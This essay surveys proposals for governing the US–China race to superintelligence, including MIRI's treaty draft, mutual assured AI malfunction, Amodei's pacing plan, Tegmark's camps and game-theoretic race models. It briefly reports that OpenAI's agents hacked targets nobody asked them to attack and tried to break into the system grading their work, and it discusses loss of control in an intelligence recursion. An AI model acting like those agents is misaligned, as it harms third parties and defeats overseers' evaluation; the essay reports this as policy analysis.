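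MIRI's draft also restricts research. If better algorithms make training ten times more efficient, a developer can stay under the limit and still get a model that used to require ten times as much computing power. Liu's complaint that red lines become outdated applies here, and MIRI's answer is to stop the research that would make the limit obsolete. This is much more intrusive than limiting hardware, because researchers can develop better algorithms at home, whereas inspectors can count the chips in a data centre.

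A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners used them for. The ban would last until AI could be developed without the dangers the agreement is meant to prevent. More drafts followed in 2026, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July, and a convention proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill.

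Aschenbrenner objects to an early deal because one side could cheat in secret, and this objection applies to any such treaty. Supporters of strict limits reasonably answer that the danger depends on where the limits are. If both countries stop a few months short of superintelligence, a cheater has to hide its work for only a few months, but if they stop three years short, it has to hide a huge project for three years while the other side looks for it and could restart its own. A stricter treaty may therefore be more stable, although it requires both governments to give up far more.

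Ending the ban could be as contentious as starting it. MIRI and the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* would both wait until development is safe, but scientists disagree about how dangerous it is now and might disagree just as much about when it had become safe. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to consent would let either prolong the ban indefinitely, but if either could end it alone, both would have a reason to prepare in case the other did.

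## Positions between racing and a treaty

A treaty won't restrain a government that expects its rival to cheat. Two proposals are meant to slow the race without relying on trust. In one, the United States and China each threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to gain dominance through superintelligence. In the other, the United States slows down while keeping its lead, and asks China to slow down too.

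### Deterrence by sabotage

The first proposal is from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang had bought his "AI War" advertisement two months before the paper came out in March 2025, yet the three reject the Manhattan Project for AGI. They describe it as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and staffed by leading researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find the compound, and the three don't believe China would wait for the project to succeed.

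China would want to stop such a project whether it expected the Americans to control their superintelligence or to lose control of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this to produce a stand-off they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which no state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They think the two countries are already close to this stand-off, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

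A government would first spy on the rival's project and might then secretly sabotage a training run, perhaps so subtly that the engineers blamed a bug. If the project continued, the government could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder of escalation clear in advance. They also want data centres to be far from cities and open enough to outside scrutiny that nobody attacks a harmless one by mistake.

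Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think people would very probably lose control of a recursion at full speed. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk, which is tens of thousands of times higher.

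The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate that followed America's brief monopoly on the bomb. But MAIM would threaten a country for what it was building, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a country that uses its weapons and allowed both superpowers to build thousands of them. The paper also mentions a closer precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Beijing or Washington might likewise threaten to sabotage an AI project and then back down.

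MAIM is meant to deter superpowers, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose a separate plan to stop terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin in the Tokyo subway, despite having limited expertise. A similar group might do far worse with an AI that could teach it to design a pathogen. Under the plan, governments would track advanced chips, perhaps with built-in features that report their location. Companies would protect their model weights, the files needed to run a model, and would block dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

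States would otherwise remain free to compete. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to build drones, attract foreign AI scientists and make more of its own chips, so that a crisis over Taiwan wouldn't cut off its supply. MAIM would allow most of what the Trump administration means by winning the AI race, and only an attempt to win it permanently would provoke an attack.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. The verification problem also affects the paper's own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), since a government that can't tell whether its rival has stopped may not know when to sabotage it either. The paper's better argument is that states will break a treaty unless someone threatens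 force. On that view, MAIM and a treaty could work together, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

### Why the threat might fail

Better algorithms are hard to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also advances through better software and hardware, which don't depend on a few enormous data centres. If a new method lets a project that used to need a conspicuous site run on a tenth as many chips, engineers may also learn to spread the work over many smaller sites. They conclude that deterrence could delay the most advanced AI but not stop it permanently. A delay might still be valuable if researchers used it to work on alignment.

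Governments may also fail to recognise the threshold. MAIM deters a state only if its leaders believe that a rival sees superintelligence as so dangerous or decisive that it would attack to prevent it. A president who considers the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, as one of Trump's advisers did, may not take the threat seriously. Even leaders who believe in superintelligence could disagree about when an ordinary project becomes a bid for dominance. From outside, a data centre serving customers may look much like one running thousands of AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, listing the definition of thresholds and the surveillance of rival projects among "wicked" problems, which have no final solution and need constant attention.

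The objection about missiles seems more serious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which today's leading AI companies generally reach level two or three. Only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. But a national project would have much better security, and it could use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, a rival could only threaten to bomb the facility. It might bomb a harmless data centre by mistake, for instance if the other side had begun to hide its research and the site looked suspicious.

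Being more open about data centres and building them far from cities would make such a mistake less likely and less deadly, but wouldn't remove the danger of nuclear escalation. The countries with the most to hide would also be the least willing to open theirs.

Security is another difficulty for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists. If that protection also keeps out Chinese and American intelligence agencies, MAIM loses the lower rungs of its escalation ladder. Security that stops terrorists but not superpowers may be achievable, because a superpower has far greater resources, but every improvement in protection makes that balance harder to maintain.

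Deterrence might even affect alignment. Governments that expected sabotage would want AI systems good at defeating a powerful enemy, and training for this might encourage them to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much difference this would make, since governments would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

They don't reject MAIM, because a race could also end in nuclear escalation and they can't say which is more dangerous. They think deterrence deserves the most attention if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent. They cite other critics on why MAIM might be unstable, including David Abecassis and, separately, Wildeford and Delaney. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM only "potentially stable" and say it needs careful maintenance. The criticisms show how much maintenance it would need, most of which would require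 the rivals to talk to each other.

### Amodei's plan to slow down while ahead

Dario Amodei became the most prominent advocate of the other position on 12 September 2026, two months after employees of AI companies published an open letter on the same subject. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to make AI more capable at a slower rate so that safety work could keep up.

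His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

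Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. The models of that time couldn't plan or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the failures that researchers need to understand. He believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

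His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
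- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. They would need help from their governments, because antitrust law may forbid competitors to make some of these agreements.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this was possible and verifiable.

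He still asked policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the answers) without permission. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

In his 2024 entente essay, Amodei wanted democracies to speed up. He now wants them to slow down, and he would seek agreement with China about safety without isolating it first. He still thinks democracies must be ahead, but he has changed his mind about what their lead is for. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic also argued that democracies must be ahead, and it credited export controls with protecting their large advantage in computing power.

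At the end of November, Amodei (2026) repeated the combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarising his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up the incident hotline. He also proposed principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people in charge. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

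### Who welcomed it and who didn't

The heads of several rival companies said they agreed. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and said companies could start before a new law or an antitrust exemption was in place, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI.

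Trump refused and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Other critics distrusted the source of the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. That gives governments a good reason to write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

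Beijing met the proposal with the same suspicion it had shown toward earlier American calls to slow down. The state-run Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but this is a second-hand report. Two months later Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, so Beijing may object more to American terms than to restraint itself.

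The cooperation camp was friendlier but wanted much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the second essay a step in the right direction. But Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *Plan A*, disagreed with what he read as Amodei's implication that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. He thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to be confident that a superintelligence is aligned. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

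A criticism of Amodei's earlier plans for a coalition also applies to his second step. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that an AI-designed pathogen or an uncontrolled AI would harm both members and non-members. A coalition that leaves out much of the world will struggle to verify what happens there or to persuade those countries that its rules are legitimate. Amodei could reply that democracies have to start somewhere and that his plan includes China in the third step. But his slowdown might have to stop before then if China didn't slow down too.

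### Can the leader slow down and stay ahead?

Without China's cooperation, the United States can't gain more time than the length of its lead. Suppose it is eight months ahead and cuts its pace in half while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts sixteen months. During that time American companies do eight months' worth of development and gain eight months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the lead would last eight months, and they would still gain eight months.

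Amodei wants an extra year or two. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. If that lead is shorter than a year, getting that extra time would also require slowing China.

Amodei's usual answer is chip controls. Stricter rules on distillation might also help, because a company that learns from American models will slow down somewhat when those models improve more slowly. But catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. If so, China would keep closing the gap for some time after America slowed down.

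The controls also have loopholes, and tightening them is risky. NDTV reports that Chinese models have narrowed the gap despite the controls, and Chinese companies have remotely rented advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, a practice that the Commerce Department's November rule targeted. Beijing can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Trump therefore has reasons to be cautious, even though he agrees with Amodei about staying ahead.

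China might also choose to slow down, but the plan gives it reasons to refuse. Under the plan, both countries should be careful, but America should stay as far ahead as possible and China still can't buy the best chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He thinks democracies need enough power to deter aggression, which could be much less than the largest lead they can get. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of world domination through superintelligence could create an intense security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. A large American lead may therefore convince Beijing that it has to catch up, even if it reassures Washington.

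Amodei's speed limit is the part of the plan that ought to appeal to China. The country in the lead would probably reach recursive self-improvement first, and that is the quickest way to turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The United States would therefore be giving up something China has good reason to fear. The offer might also be more convincing because it goes against the United States' own wish for the largest possible lead.

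Chinese officials would still need to believe that the limit was real. Evaluators such as METR, working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, could help, but METR is American, and Chinese officials may not trust its findings. They would also worry that a later president could abolish the limit once a lead of a few months looked decisive.

Lifland would deal with the mistrust by having American companies pause first. He wants them to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate a mutual slowdown. If China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Each month of the pause would shorten the American lead by a month. That is a lot to give up to learn China's intentions, and a refusal might come late or be hard to distinguish from slow diplomacy.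 But Chinese officials would find a real pause harder to dismiss as propaganda than an essay that also asks for tighter chip controls.

Amodei's position can therefore last, but probably for months rather than years unless the controls work very well or China agrees to limits. If the controls did work that well, Beijing would be unable to catch up with a rival it couldn't trust, and Hendrycks and colleagues would expect it to consider sabotage.

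## How safety organisations divided

In October 2025 Max Tegmark sorted the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think someone is bound to build it, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and would prefer that their own company or country build it. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race, because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, to bring tyranny or to kill everyone.

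Camp A is broader than the race-to-win camp. Camp A also includes an engineer who wants OpenAI to beat Google, even if she never thinks about competition with China.

Tegmark also thought the camps wanted different laws. He associated Camp A with self-regulation and voluntary commitments, and Camp B with binding standards like those that keep untested medicines off the market.

Tegmark's evidence for the split was who had signed two public statements. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Two years later, Tegmark invited the head of every American frontier AI company to sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and none did. He didn't conclude that everyone at those companies was in Camp A, because someone at one of them had told Tegmark he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career.

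### People who fit neither camp

The commenter Raemon agreed that the disagreement was real but disliked the invitation to pick a side, which he thought would entrench the two sides. He also pointed out that some people never want superintelligence, while others only want to wait until it is safe. Several people replied that this distinction makes no practical difference yet, because both groups need a moratorium. The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI, for example, disagree mainly about what should happen after a moratorium.

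Another commenter wanted governments to try for global coordination and researchers to prepare in case it failed. Meanwhile, the commenter thought, a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. By Tegmark's definitions, this person both opposes the race and supports a company in it.

A former alignment researcher defended a similar combination in *Plan 1 and Plan 2*. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well if nobody can stop it. Someone who thinks Plan 1 is a long shot can still hope it works. The researcher believed that Plan 2 received far more money, so even people who had more faith in Plan 2 might do more good by putting extra effort into Plan 1. Asking everyone to choose a side could also drive sincere Plan 2 researchers closer to people who want the status of building superintelligence and have convinced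 themselves they would build it most safely.

Other commenters doubted that the plans were so compatible. One observed that people who are optimistic about alignment and aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to go faster. Another listed reasons a sincere person might oppose Plan 1 itself. A long pause could become unstable, and enforcing it could create a stifling bureaucracy. Governments might also refuse to act until they had seen frightening demonstrations of AI, and somebody would have to race to build those. The two plans are therefore easy to reconcile for a researcher who studies deception in existing models, but much harder to reconcile for a company deciding whether to train a more powerful one.

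A commenter on Tegmark's post, who leaned towards Camp A, complained that Camp B had no political strategy. The commenter found vague calls for a worldwide ban unconvincing while Russia was fighting a major war in Europe and China was threatening an American ally, and would have preferred something more like New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 supplies much of the missing detail, but it would still need governments willing to sign it.

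### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which they would lift only if scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

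The statement has gathered at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Their agreement shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but it reveals little about what they would do about China, which the statement doesn't mention.

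An OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post refused to sign the statement but encouraged any colleagues who agreed with it to do so. The employee argued that nobody has an agreed definition of superintelligence or a way to separate work on it from work on AI in general. The employee also feared that a prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret.

Tegmark had left the definitions vague on purpose. He wanted people to agree on the need for a ban before experts worked out the wording, and he compared this to laws against child pornography, whose drafters settled who counted as a child only after there was broad support for a ban. This reasonably answers the complaint about definitions, but even a precisely worded ban could lead developers to work in secret.

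Another commenter would happily have signed if the statement had required only scientific consensus, and not public buy-in as well. They pointed out that the public had once opposed seat-belt laws and the smallpox vaccine, and they didn't want a poll to decide something so important. Someone replied that public buy-in didn't require a referendum, only some way for people to have a say in whether superintelligence gets built.

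### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together.

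The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this had let many people sign who thought a slowdown was premature.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led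 by the US government.

Support for the letter varied between companies. Andrew Trask estimated on the first evening that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. His estimate, quoted by Mowshowitz, used staff numbers from LinkedIn. The letter had been public for only a few hours, so these percentages don't show how many employees disagreed with it.

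The Decoder noted that the signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow down together to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought an American-backed effort was essential to "the liberties of the free world", which sounds closer to Amodei's entente. Dean Ball of OpenAI believed the United States and China would be enough to start with. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. People from both of Tegmark's camps could sign because the letter left open whether the race should stop now.

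Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too mild. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety in the same way. He also thought security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz shared some of his frustration but supported the letter, because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded one.

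A senior employee's signature did not commit the company either. Mark Zuckerberg's chief scientist had signed the letter, but in September Zuckerberg rejected calls for a slowdown and said each company should be responsible for the safety of its own models, according to Reuters' *Les leaders du secteur technologique et les gouvernements divisés face aux craintes*.

### Where ten organisations stand

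The table below is based on what organisations and their leading figures have published. A name in brackets means the position comes from that person. An empty cell means the evidence is missing, not that the organisation is opposed.

| Organisation | Wants a US lead | Supports chip controls | Supports talks with China | Supports binding limits on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Opposes a race to AGI (Tegmark) | | | Yes, a prohibition until it is safe and has public support |
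| MIRI | | Would track chips under a treaty | Yes, to agree on a joint ban | Yes, with a cap on the size of training runs |
| ControlAI | | | | |
| Center for AI Safety | Wants the US to compete but not seek sole dominance (Hendrycks) | Would track advanced chips (Hendrycks) | | Prefers deterrence to a voluntary moratorium (Hendrycks) |
| AI Futures Project | Only as a fallback if China keeps racing (Lifland) | | Yes, to negotiate a mutual slowdown (Lifland) | Yes, through an international agreement |
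| RAND | | | | |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | | | | |
| Concordia AI | | | | Has published red lines, but without legal force |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, on safety (Amodei) | Wants a legal speed limit but no ban (Amodei) |
| OpenAI | Yes, in 2025 | | | Wants shared limits (Altman and Brockman) |

The rows for RAND and ControlAI, a campaign group, are blank because filling them would mean relying on other people's descriptions. Tegmark links RAND to the entente strategy, and a commenter under his post places ControlAI firmly in Camp B. The row for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is also blank.

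Anthropic is the clearest exception to Tegmark's scheme. Tegmark would put it in Camp A, and Amodei still gives a Camp A reason for rejecting a pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (from his November 2026 essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). But Tegmark expected Camp A to prefer voluntary commitments, and Amodei now wants binding laws. One such law might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

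These laws would still allow companies to build superintelligence, but more slowly and with more testing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to ban it permanently. Tegmark's line still separates people fairly well on this question, with the Future of Life Institute and MIRI on one side and Anthropic on the other.

Views on chip controls separate the organisations less clearly. Anthropic supports export controls to keep China behind. MIRI would track chips to enforce a treaty that would also restrict American companies, and Hendrycks would track them partly to keep them away from terrorists. All three policies require knowing where the chips are, but someone could easily support one and oppose another. None of the table's ten rows records support for both export controls against China and a treaty to ban superintelligence. Many cells are empty, so this is weak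 evidence that the two are hard to combine.

Individual authors do combine pressure with cooperation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be prepared to threaten China with "throttling", a threat that would appeal to many people who want America ahead. He would use it to encourage a deal that slows both countries, which is what the cooperation camp wants.

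The US may also be able to slow down without giving up its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might slow down too. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, someone who insists on staying ahead can still support strict rules at home, even without a deal with China.

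Hendrycks is hard to assign to one side. His paper with Schmidt and Wang relies on the threat of sabotage and dismisses a voluntary moratorium, but a few months later he signed the Shanghai scientists' call for verifiable red lines. He could support both without contradiction, since a state might threaten sabotage to enforce a red line.

A company's official position can also hide disagreement among its staff. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story.

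### Who changed position, and why

OpenAI's public position has changed considerably since March 2025, when it warned the Trump administration that state AI laws could make America lose its lead and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Sixteen months later it endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. On 30 November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, and for companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

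Critics of the race have argued that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned. This conflicts with a central assumption of the race-to-win camp, that the winner could use an aligned superintelligence as it wished.

Reuters notes that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He then spent a decade trying to build it. He now says he would accept a different kind of restriction. He may have said so partly to repair OpenAI's reputation after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

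Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 was partly a response to that attack, though he still wanted democracies to stay ahead.

The attack also affected Mowshowitz's views. Before it, he opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought it was too early, particularly with such poor tools for doing it, but he wanted companies to spend more on safety and governments to prepare for a slowdown. After the attack, he wrote that OpenAI in particular might have to halt work to fix severe alignment problems, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they needed to do the same.

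A commenter under Tegmark's post had moved further, and before any of these events. The commenter used to want to build superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but gave that up after realising how hard it would be to align. They now support a ban but expect it to fail, so they still work on ideas that might make Camp A's approach less deadly.

Mowshowitz quotes someone identified only as Nick, who changed his mind about slowing AI development because safety research had become faster. Nick used to compare slowing down to slightly delaying a roller coaster, and thought that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing. Then he saw how much AI agents helped the best alignment researchers he knew, and he now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. The agents also help companies build more powerful models, so the delay would have to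 restrict that work while still letting safety researchers use the agents.

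## When it is rational to race

The camps disagree largely about what a government should do when it can't tell what its rival will do. Game theorists have two standard models of this situation. In one, each side gains by breaking an agreement not to race. In the other, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as its rival does.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. In the table below, the suspects are the United States and China, and the numbers show how much the United States values each outcome. China values them in the same way, with the roles reversed.

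| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3 | 0 |
| US races | 4 | 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, so it races. China reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

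The other game is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits alone gets nothing.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 3 | 1 |

In a trust dilemma, the United States prefers to hold back if China does, and to race if China does. Either mutual restraint or mutual racing lasts once both sides expect it. An agreement needs no penalties, because neither side wants to cheat while the other complies, but each side needs to know that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, whereas the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, China will" assumes a prisoner's dilemma.

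### Four assumptions and four sets of numbers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that someone who starts with the first table should end up with something like the second. They say a country is racing if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI first. They find four assumptions behind the view that a country should do this:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
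2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma above and revise its numbers three times.

| Outcome for one country | Start | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
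|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision makes mutual racing worse. They expect a race to increase the risk of several catastrophes, including war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines, and solving alignment would not by itself prevent these. They also expect it to weaken safety research, in line with a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which competition makes AI teams less cautious. Much safety research tests for dangerous behaviour, and a bad result is of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

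The second revision makes racing alone less attractive, because the first country to build AGI might not dominate the rest without a large lead, and its rival could narrow the gap by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. An intelligence explosion could produce a large enough lead, but it would also make the government more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would have no strategic advantage.

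After two revisions, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but the United States still has no reason to hold back. If China holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3 to the United States. If China races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0.

Only the third revision turns the game into a trust dilemma. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could develop safety methods together, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war. Two countries that held back without cooperating would miss most of these benefits, and their payoffs would be closer to those in the previous column. The table therefore supports restraint only if the governments can cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking of outcomes.

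### How sure a country must be

How much a government needs to trust its rival depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their ranking, so any answer is only as reliable as the payoff estimates.

Suppose the payoffs are those in the stag hunt table above, where mutual restraint is worth 4. Let *p* be the probability that China races. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) to the United States, because it gets nothing if it holds back and China races. Racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so the United States should race if it thinks China is more likely than not to race.

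A small change in the value of cooperation changes the threshold a lot. The threshold rises to two-thirds if mutual restraint is worth 5, and falls to zero if it is worth only 3, which means that any chance that China will race is a reason to race.

This calculation assumes that China's decision doesn't depend on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that no country is certain to race, and that American racing would make Chinese racing more likely by convincing Beijing that it has no alternative. Suppose China will definitely race if the United States does, and cooperation is still worth 4. Racing is worth 1, so restraint is better unless China is more than 75% likely to race anyway. Even if mutual restraint is worth only 3, the threshold rises from zero to two-thirds. A country with this much influence over its rival may have good reason to hold back even if cooperation brings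 no special benefits. But its restraint can influence the rival only if the rival sees and believes it in time.

### How dangerous AGI must be

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also at RAND, worked out when a race to AGI has this structure.

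In the model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with less attention to safety. One of them will certainly build AGI. The first to do so receives a prize *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both, representing the added risk of catastrophe.

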